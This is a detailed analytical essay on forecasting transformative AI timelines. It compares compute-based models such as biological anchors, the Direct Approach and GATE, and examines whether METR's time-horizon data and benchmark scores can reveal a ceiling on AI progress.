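His model still has input limits. With the original settings, a single training run can use at most 10% of the world's AI chips. Once a run reaches that share, around 2029, training compute grows only about 25% a year.

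Epoch AI's GATE model also calculates spending, rather than assuming a fixed path for investment. A planner in the model divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, taking into account the later returns from automation. Building up quickly costs extra, which keeps the planner from putting everything into chips at once. With the median parameters, GATE gives 2034. In this kind of model, a spending cap depends on expected returns, so evidence that AI is profitable raises both the cap and the rate. In Cotra's model, the cap is a fixed share of GDP.

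### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) keeps the same supply side but replaces the biological estimates with measurements of language models. It starts from the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. For a model with N parameters trained on n tokens (pieces of words), the average error in predicting the next token is

$$L=L_\infty+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

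where L∞ is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. The excess, L − L∞, measures how far the model's writing still differs from human writing, on average per token. An ideal judge who starts with no idea whether a person or the model wrote a text needs about

$$k\approx\frac{\ln 9}{L-L_\infty}$$

tokens to be 90% sure. Human judges are slower, so Epoch AI multiplies k by a slowdown factor. If the result is longer than a typical scientific paper, a human judge can't tell the model's papers from a scientist's. Epoch AI then assumes that the model is as competent as the scientist, and that AI which can automate science is transformative.

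The method gives an upper bound on the requirement, because the true figure would be lower if AI found better ways to do science than imitating scientists, or transformed the economy by some other route first. The bound depends on the assumption that a model is as competent as an expert if nobody can tell their text apart, which is much less obvious for a research programme than for a game of chess. Epoch AI also extends the scaling law from internet text to scientific writing, and to training runs far larger than any DeepMind measured.

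The published forecast put a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), an outside review on the EA Forum, then varied the two unmeasured parameters. The middle column below is a rough calculation from DeepMind's exponents, using the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Assumption | Extra compute needed | Median date |
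|---|---|---|
| Published: human judges 6.6 to 433 times slower than ideal | none | 2033 |
| Judges 5 to 100 times slower | 300-fold | 2039 |
| The model must fool judges for ten papers' length, not one | 3 million-fold | 2057 |
| Judges 2 to 5 times slower | 100 million-fold | 2076 |

Such modest changes matter so much because of the scaling law. When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the excess error shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With DeepMind's values of 0.34 and 0.28, that exponent is about −0.15, so making a model ten times harder to detect takes about three million times as much compute.

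Epoch AI caps both the share of world output that anyone would spend on a training run and how far algorithms can improve, so later factors of ten take longer to obtain. The first 300-fold increase in the requirement adds six years, while a later increase of only about 33-fold, from 3 million-fold to 100 million-fold, adds 19. The comparison is approximate because the review's changes also narrowed some of the ranges, and the 21% chance of no arrival by 2100 pulls the median later too.

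The reviewers could bring the median forward only slightly. The earliest they could produce was 2025, because the interactive model excludes any requirement that an existing training run had already met.

The scaling law was another source of error. In April 2024 Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and found that the fit didn't match DeepMind's own data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into a version of the forecast that Epoch AI had released as code, which uses somewhat different assumptions. The median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. Epoch AI had offered the model as a framework for thinking about timelines and warned against relying on its exact dates. That warning seems right, since refitting one equation moved the median date by a decade.

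### What later data did to these forecasts

Cotra's biological anchors forecast now looks about 20 years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra started from a paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. She acknowledged that this step was weak, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

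Algorithms for leading models have in fact become about three times as efficient each year, which halves the compute requirement every seven or eight months. In the blog's view, AlexNet misled her because it was an old, easy target, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains there.

Spending and hardware prices, by contrast, changed about as fast as Cotra expected. The blog also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast.

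Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040 when he built it (2043 according to the blog). John Crox, whose work the blog relies on, updated the model in two steps in early 2025.

| Inputs | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original values | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

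This breakdown weakens the blog's explanation. Faster growth and better hardware figures together brought the date forward by only about five years, less than the 5,000-fold cut in the requirement did on its own. According to the blog, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but the blog's 2030 figure for Davidson's model also depends on the lower requirement.

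The lower requirement is also a judgement. Crox guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's gap to work out how much more effective compute would raise that to 100%. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. His three scenarios, some with slower growth, put full automation in 2026, 2028 and about 2035, and his overall estimate was 2030. The 2026 scenario has failed, and the other two have not yet been properly tested. The shift from 2040 to about 2030 therefore combines a measured correction to the rate of progress with a still very uncertain estimate of how much more effective compute is needed.

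Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection to biological anchors. He expected some new paradigm to make the compute calculation irrelevant, probably well before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such paradigm had arrived by early 2026, and the only break in trend since Cotra wrote, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, was too small to matter over the twelve factors of ten that her forecast had to cover. It mattered a good deal to forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon, because they have a much shorter distance left to cover.

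### Power, chips and money

Crox also listed the limits that could stop training runs from growing. He put the energy limit at about 10²⁹ FLOP for a single run, the limits on chip production and data at about 10³⁰, and the limit from delays in moving data within a data centre at about 10³¹. GPT-4 took about 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year from 2022, the largest run would reach these levels around 2028, 2030 and 2031. He expected growth to slow before then, so that runs would reach most of the limits after 2030.

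Funding also becomes harder to sustain at about the same time. Crox calculated that, on the current trend, a data centre for training the next generation of AI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Serving the model to customers would cost roughly as much again, bringing the total close to $1 trillion. He doubted that anyone would spend this much unless transformative AI looked very close, so he projected that annual growth in training compute would fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold by 2030.

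Companies have some room to make training runs larger without spending more on compute overall. Training GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A company that put half of such a budget into one run could make that run almost nine times larger. That would make up for about a year and a half of lost growth in training compute, but a company can do it only once.

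Chip factories set a slower limit. In a comment on the 2022 critique of Cotra's report, a reader who works near the industry pointed out that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every 4 years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. The chipmaker TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020. If both trends continued, one factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080. If factory costs grew more slowly, at 13% a year, that would happen after 2100.

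Another reader answered that factories have become more productive as they have become more expensive, so the cost of each chip has stayed fairly steady. The first reader replied that nobody can build a fiftieth of a factory. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines used in these factories, sold only 42 of them in 2021, for about €150 million each.

If society refused to spend a growing share of its income on factories, and if improvement in chips depends on that spending, the price of compute might halve only every 20 years. In the earlier illustration, this delays transformative AI from 2038 to 2044 for a requirement of 10³², and from 2055 to about 2169 for a requirement of 10³⁶. Such slow progress therefore acts much like a cap when the requirement is large.

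### If compute slows in 2030

The delay from such a slowdown depends on the remaining distance and on whether algorithmic progress slows too. The next table is an illustration that starts at the beginning of 2027, with compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving threefold each year. From 2030, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, roughly the gain from cheaper hardware alone.

| Increase in effective compute still needed | No slowdown | Compute slows | Compute and algorithms both slow |
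|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1 million-fold | 2032 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 1 billion-fold | 2035 | 2039 | 2052 |

In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as it might if each improvement requires larger experiments than the last. For a million-fold increase, slower compute growth alone adds about two years, and slower algorithmic progress adds another six. Crox slowed algorithmic progress at half the rate of compute.

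AI that does research could make up for some of the lost compute, though it too would need chips for its experiments. Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR assumes that compute and algorithms will keep improving. On the figures above, that is fairly safe if AI needs only another thousandfold increase in effective compute. If it needs a billionfold increase, the date depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve after 2030.

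## Whether data can show a ceiling before it is reached

A forecaster who suspects a ceiling would like to find it in the record of past progress instead of guessing at it. The difficulty is that an S-curve follows an exponential almost exactly until it gets near its ceiling. Call the ceiling K, and let E be the level that this early exponential would have reached by a given date. The logistic formula then rearranges to

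$$H=\frac{E}{1+E/K}$$

where H is the level on the S-curve. The table shows how the two curves separate when the early doubling time is four months.

| E as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall of the S-curve | Distance from the inflection point | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27 months before | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 9% | 13 months before | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 20% | 8 months before | 5 months |
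| 50% | 33% | 4 months before | 6 months |
| 100% | 50% | at the inflection point | 8 months |
| 200% | 67% | 4 months after | 12 months |

The S-curve's shortfall from the exponential grows from 9% to 50% in only 3.3 doublings of E, or about 13 months. Before those 13 months, the two curves are nearly identical.

Time horizon measurements are too noisy to reveal a 9% gap between an S-curve and an exponential. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times on the older task suite. The exponential that matches an S-curve's early growth doesn't reach 2.3 times the S-curve's value until it is at 1.3 times the ceiling, about six weeks after the inflection point. A single measurement this noisy therefore can't rule out the exponential until more than half of the growth is over.

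Averaging over many AI models reduces the error, but slowly. If each measurement had an independent error of that size, METR would need about 75 models at the same point on the curve to detect a 9% shortfall. Its January 2026 trend was based on 11 leading models. Some of the error is common to all the models because they attempt the same tasks, and this part cancels when METR compares one model with another. METR would therefore need fewer than 75, though nobody knows how many fewer.

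The forecaster also has to estimate the early exponential from the same data, so the slowdown makes the fitted line less steep and hides part of the shortfall. Suppose METR had two years of evenly spaced, perfectly accurate measurements, ending when the shortfall reached 9%. A straight line fitted to their logarithms would be 2% less steep than the true early growth, and the last measurement would be only about 3% below that line.

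A bend in the trend would show up first in the newest models, which METR measures least accurately. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried alternative curves that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, while most other models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%. Counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes cut its horizon to nine hours, even though its results were strictly better, because the fitted success curve became steeper.

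Errors in the human times matter too. Some of the longest tasks probably count as long only because someone overestimated how long they take humans, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. If a 30% correction is needed, the error is large enough to hide an S-curve until about five months before its inflection point.

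### What happened with epidemics and oil

Forecasters in other fields have had the same problem with S-curves for decades. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) collects cases and explains why the fits fail. S-curves usually fit completed processes very well, such as the early Chinese outbreaks of COVID-19. When they are fitted to a process that is still growing, they tend to put the inflection point close to the present and leave the ceiling very uncertain.

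In July 2020, for example, a peer-reviewed paper forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. The model did not include later waves, which explains part of the error, but forecasts of this type consistently predicted that outbreaks would end earlier than they did. Oil forecasters had more data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since the amount of oil in the ground is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising.

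Sandberg and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulated epidemic, refitting a logistic curve each day as cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real inflection point. Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit to METR's data looks like another instance, since it put the inflection point eight months before they published.

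Early data can be used to estimate the growth rate well but the ceiling K hardly at all, because the damping factor in the logistic equation, 1 − H/K, is close to 1 while H is small compared with K. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate the ceiling but add little information about the early growth rate.

Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but this is only useful if the process really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a process that grows at a constant percentage rate until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Two such processes with different ceilings follow the same path until the lower one reaches its halfway point, so no amount of perfect data from before then could distinguish them. A resource that is plentiful until it suddenly becomes scarce could produce this kind of growth. Fitting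 a logistic curve anyway would give a definite ceiling, but the certainty would come from the choice of formula.

The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and if the majority behaves differently, sales to enthusiasts cannot be used to predict how many people will eventually buy it. Similarly, in a simulated epidemic with two groups of people, two quite different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation gave case counts that were identical for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

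Most of the record of AI progress comes from tasks that a computer can mark, which may not be representative. METR updated its test in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), abilities that a computer can check were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. If very long projects depend more on judgement than short ones, steady growth on short tasks is weak evidence about where progress on long projects will slow.

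Outside knowledge is the main way to improve estimates of a ceiling from early data. In one test, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate as well, and 1.04 when they already knew it. But they also assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and nobody has such a range for AI's time horizon. A quantity like the automation fraction is easier to forecast in this respect because it can't exceed 100%.

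They also advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, because such estimates tend to settle at about twice the current level when there is no better information. This advice assumes the damping grows at least in proportion to the level.

### Four shapes for METR's data

Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how far METR's own data narrows down the path of AI progress. Moss gave every AI an ability score and every task a difficulty. Difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random amount, since two tasks of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty. The chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Moss estimated all of these together from the passes and failures on Time Horizon 1.1, under four assumptions about how ability changes with release date.

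A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The quadratic allows growth to accelerate, and the power law can curve upward or downward. The saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability, so the time horizon also levels off when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

All four curves fit about equally well. Moss scored how well each one predicts observations left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The curves' predicted success rates were also almost equally accurate. But their forecasts were very different. The table gives the average date, with a 95% interval, at which each curve crosses a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss took 125 years as the AI Futures Project's mark for an Automated Coder.

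| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

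The three curves without a ceiling reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, and a 125-year horizon within 31 months of each other. The saturating curve levels off before a one-month horizon in nearly every simulation. A forecaster who chose it would thus predict that AI will never cross a threshold that another forecaster, with the same data and an equally good fit, expects it to cross within two years.

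Recent acceleration doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling, because an S-curve with a ceiling on ability also speeds up in its first half. The power law could have fitted a slowdown, but its best fit accelerated. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date hardly differed from the one Moss had assumed at the start, so the data were as uninformative about a singularity as about a ceiling.

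A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to 2019, and guessed that over the whole period only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit well. Moss added the older measurements and found that the four scores moved even closer together, to within about three points of each other. The longer record has a visible kink, which Moss had already dated to around the start of the newer data, and none of the smooth curves fits it well. A straight line with a break in it might fit better than all four, but Moss did not test one.

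Moss's estimates of the horizon itself differ much more from METR's. At 80% success, a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, so the success rate on the median task of a given length overstates the average. Allowing for this, Moss put the best models' 80% horizon at about six minutes. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, and a statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's that gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's guessed task times as real differences in difficulty.

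This kind of error changes the dates far less than the choice of curve. By Moss's figures, allowing for unusually hard tasks delays the 80% crossings by 10 to 20 months. All the intervals are too narrow anyway, because Moss treated the human times as exact.

### Whether the scale could create a ceiling

Moss assumed, as METR does, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. To relate human time to difficulty, they fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve is close to a straight line, except for a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

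To check that the spline was an improvement and not just more flexible, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the spline barely changes the latest horizons.

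Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Estimating the horizons does not involve release dates, so the method does not force them onto a straight line. They also plotted the ability scores without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The steady growth so far therefore does not depend on how METR converts difficulty into hours.

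METR's 228 tasks stop at 30 hours, so how quickly difficulty rises with length beyond that is unknown. If each doubling in length added twice as much difficulty between 30 and 300 hours as it does below 30, the time horizon of an AI improving at a constant pace would go from doubling every four months to doubling every eight, as it would at the inflection point of an S-curve. If difficulty stayed flat over some range of lengths, the horizon would rise sharply, which would look like superexponential growth. In both cases the chart would change shape even though AI kept improving at the same pace.

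They also found that an AI's repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same result. METR runs each AI several times on each task, and in 83% of cases all the runs succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this would happen only about 60% of the time. Running the same AI again on the same tasks therefore does little to make the estimate more precise, and adding new tasks would help more.

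### How well the data fix the growth rate

The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is much more robust than the estimated horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in human task times, which other analyses ignore, affects the trend. Counting failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

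An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the slope of the trend alone, so only an error that changes with task length can affect the rate. If a task recorded as t hours really takes a typical person a·tᶜ hours, the true doubling time is

$$D_{\text{true}}=\frac{D_{\text{measured}}}{c}$$

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias of this sort because METR has not published the necessary data, which ErnestScribbler has requested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical engineer and c is above 1. If c were 1.1, for instance, a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 119 days.

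Other task sets also show unreliable levels but steadier growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to the 4.3 months of Moss's straight line. Its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and its horizon for GPT-4 is 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. *Think Fast* (2026) measures AI that must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its horizons were also noisy, and an exponential fit the data better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. But the doubling time was about a year. With longer tasks included, it was 319 days with an interval from 155 to 612 days, so the rate was uncertain by a factor of four even though the trend was robust to every choice the analysts made.

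The check on human times also leaves out the choice of tasks and the choice of starting date, which matter more for the rate. Changing either one has moved METR's doubling time by a fifth or more. Better measurement would not remove the dependence on the starting date, because the growth rate itself changed.

Epoch AI tried to measure that change in its test for acceleration, which favoured separate lines for reasoning and other models. It also dropped single observations to see whether the ranking of the curves would change. On each of the three measures that had sped up, several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the best one, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

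Scoring curves on predictions six months ahead is a fair test for choosing between growth rates, but it would seldom reveal a ceiling. Suppose Epoch AI had included an S-curve, and AI was following one, with E at a tenth of the ceiling. A forecaster who assumed exponential growth at the current rate would overestimate E six months later by only 6%.

METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic has similar limits. According to Infobae, METR thought the company's true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, relative to its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

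### The ceilings that the record excludes

The data put a lower limit on the ceiling, because a low ceiling would already have caused a visible shortfall from the trend. The limit depends on the smallest shortfall that the measurements can detect. If an AI is on trend and a shortfall by a factor of 2.3 would be visible, the ceiling must be at least 1.8 times the AI's horizon. If METR could detect a shortfall of a third, the lower limit would be three times the horizon.

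For a horizon of 12 hours these minimums are 21 and 36 hours. Both are far below the one-month threshold of 167 hours, and a working year is more than 50 times as long as the higher one. The steady trend therefore excludes only ceilings that would stop AI well short of any milestone in the forecasts. It does not exclude a ceiling of 150 or 1,500 hours, either of which would stop AI before it reached a working year. A forecaster who rules those out is relying on the arguments about human work and about methods.

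The growth rate is known far more precisely than the ceiling. For a given set of tasks and starting date, METR's interval for the doubling time is within about a quarter of the estimate either way, and the choice of starting date changes the estimate by about a factor of two. For most thresholds, this amounts to an uncertainty of one to four years in the forecast date, which each new model reduces a little.

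New models reduce the uncertainty about the ceiling only when AI is already close to it. In the earlier illustration, with a ceiling of 2,200 hours and a threshold of 2,000, the horizon is 9% below the plain exponential in month 18, when it is still only 200 hours. The gap grows to 50% in month 31, when the plain exponential would have reached the threshold. A forecaster who waited for a clear signal would learn of the 13-month delay at about that time.

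## Whether a test's ceiling is a limit of AI

Most of the plateaus people cite in AI progress are on tests whose scores can't exceed 100%, so they are weak evidence about K, the ceiling on AI itself. A measure with no maximum can mislead a forecaster in the opposite way, by rising steadily while AI makes no progress on something the measure leaves out.

### Why percentages level off

If AI keeps improving, its score on a test must level off as it nears 100%, however fast the underlying ability is growing. Ho and colleagues note that a test can only compare models in the middle of its range. It can't separate models that all score 0% or all score 100%, even if some are much better than others. Models pass through the middle quickly, so one test seldom covers enough time to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

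The table shows a hypothetical AI's results on a test whose tasks each take a person one hour. The AI's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every year. The last column converts these odds into a time horizon, using METR's formula and the slope from its 2025 data.

| Year | Success rate | Odds of success | Logarithm of the odds (base 3) | 50% time horizon |
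|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.04 | −3 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1 | 10% | 0.11 | −2 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 25% | 0.33 | −1 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 75% | 3 | 1 | 3.6 hours |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 2 | 13 hours |
| 6 | 96% | 27 | 3 | 46 hours |

The same seven test results show different trends depending on the scale. In percentage points, progress is fastest between years 2 and 4 and has nearly stopped by year 6. In hours, progress accelerates, and the final year adds more than all the earlier years together. On the logarithmic scale, progress continues at a constant rate.

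Near the top of a test, a few points can represent a lot of progress. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about five, as much as going from 50% to 84%. But converting scores into odds doesn't correct for errors in the test. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, an AI that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and its odds stay at 19 to 1 however much more capable it becomes. To tell a test's ceiling from a limit of AI, researchers can give the same models harder tasks and see whether the newer ones still do better.

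### How time horizon can hide a limit

Time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids this problem, but it can keep rising even when AI has a real limit. Suppose that one task in ten, at every length, requires something an AI can't do, and that the AI improves steadily at the other nine. Its success rate can never pass 90%. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is only about 23% shorter than it would be without the limit, and it doubles at the same pace. Its 80% horizon is less than half as long as it would otherwise be, but also keeps doubling, and it never has a 95% horizon. If this AI had to do 20 such tasks in a row with nobody checking its work, it would complete them all at most about 12% of the time.

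Marcus made a similar complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and some forecasters said the model had "broken" the chart. He replied that the model had run out of tasks only at the 50% level, that METR's suite still had plenty of room at 80%, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. By that estimate, the suite had reached its ceiling at 50% but still had room for two more doublings at 80%.

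The choice of tasks can also hide a limit. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can mark every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgements. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the AI to conserve a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far, since AI could not have progressed from seconds to hours of software work without becoming far more useful to programmers. But if AI has a limit in the kinds of work that METR left out, METR's trend would not reveal it. Lee adds that in real workplaces goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done a task well.

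### Capability has no unit of its own

None of the columns in the table above shows how fast the AI "really" improved, because nobody has a unit of AI capability. Temperature does have units, and going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, so we can say whether warming has slowed. Test scores mostly just rank performance. Someone who goes from 40% to 60% on a French test has improved, but it would be odd to say that their French is now 50% better.

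A coding benchmark score, for example, is evidence of software engineering ability only if it reflects how well a model solves problems of that sort, and if solving them well reflects how good the model is at software engineering. If both relationships are reasonably strong, the better model will usually score higher. A forecaster would need both to be almost exact to conclude that one model is twice as good as another, or that it improved by less than the previous model did.

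Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI finds that the leading models' scores on its capabilities index have risen in a straight line since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The size of a point depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different shape might fit about as well and change the spacing between models. People also design tests for the models of their day. If each new generation of tests covered a different range of difficulty from the last, the index could make a curved trend look straight or a straight one look curved. Time horizon also depends on which tasks people chose, so the speed-up that both measures show in 2024 may partly be a shared artefact.

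Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, states that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. Raw hours are an especially poor unit for measuring progress. If each extra hour counted the same, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, would be larger than all the progress before it.

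Changing the scale doesn't change the date when AI reaches a threshold, provided that the forecaster converts the threshold too. If AI passes 2,000 hours in March 2029, it passes the equivalent index score in the same month. The forecast date changes only if the forecaster extends a straight line on a different scale. A change of scale can therefore affect whether progress appears to be slowing, but not whether AI ever reaches a threshold. If AI's performance has a ceiling below the threshold, AI will never reach the threshold on any scale that ranks models correctly.

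### The dispute over RE-Bench

The AI 2027 modellers based their second forecasting method on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They predicted when AI would "saturate" the benchmark, then estimated how long it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder. To predict the saturation date, they fitted a logistic curve to past scores and set its upper limit at what they thought was the highest achievable score.

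titotal, the physicist who criticised the forecast, objected that the modellers had chosen the ceiling themselves. They agreed that it was a guess, but considered it better than having no fit. They saw no sense in giving weight to a curve that levels off at 0.5, because they knew that reference solutions score 1.0 and thought much higher scores were possible.

An illustration shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the best score was 0.2 a year ago and is 0.4 now, and the forecaster wants to know when it will reach 0.9. A logistic with any of these ceilings passes exactly through both points:

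| Ceiling the forecaster chooses | Time until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 1.0 | 2.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years |
| 2.0 | 1.5 years |

The modellers were right that 0.5 can't be the test's ceiling, since a solution that scores 1.0 exists. However, human expertise went into the reference solutions, so they don't prove that AI of the present kind could score 1.0. It could stall at 0.5, but a fitted ceiling of 0.5 is hardly evidence that it will, because S-curves fitted to unfinished growth tend to put the ceiling too close to the current level.

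titotal's objection does more damage to the forecast's claim to be an extrapolation. Once the modellers choose the ceiling, the date depends heavily on their opinion. They also said that they had adjusted the saturation dates for other reasons after fitting the curve, and should have made this clearer. They liked titotal's analysis showing that the dates were inconsistent with their own time-horizon trend, and accepted that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the method altogether.

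### METR's longer tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR raised the 16-hour ceiling of its test when Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. If AI had been levelling off just beyond the old limit, results on the longer tasks should have shown it.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February would grow to about 46 by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the report fits the earlier measurement. The jump in early 2026 now looks more like real progress than a quirk of a test with too few hard tasks.

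At that pace, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 reaches one working month in spring 2027 and one working year in May 2028. These dates assume nothing changes and apply only to the sort of task METR can measure at those lengths.

The exception was work that calls for judgement. AI designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and it was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, connects this to reinforcement learning, which is hard to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

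A score of zero is hard to interpret, because tests have floors as well as ceilings. If the chance that AI designs a useful evaluation rose twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, a batch of 30 designs would still contain no useful one more than half the time. So METR's result shows that AI can't yet do this part of research reliably, but not how far away it is or how fast it is improving. The philosophy task gives a better measure of the gap, though one round of testing can't establish a trend. METR gave a related warning about its study at Anthropic, where the index that showed faster progress covers easily checked tasks and, as Infobae reports, may overstate the real improvement.

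### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents succeed at tasks from its own research, grouped by how long each would take a person. It published its first report of this kind on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks that involved launching one and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader groups, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

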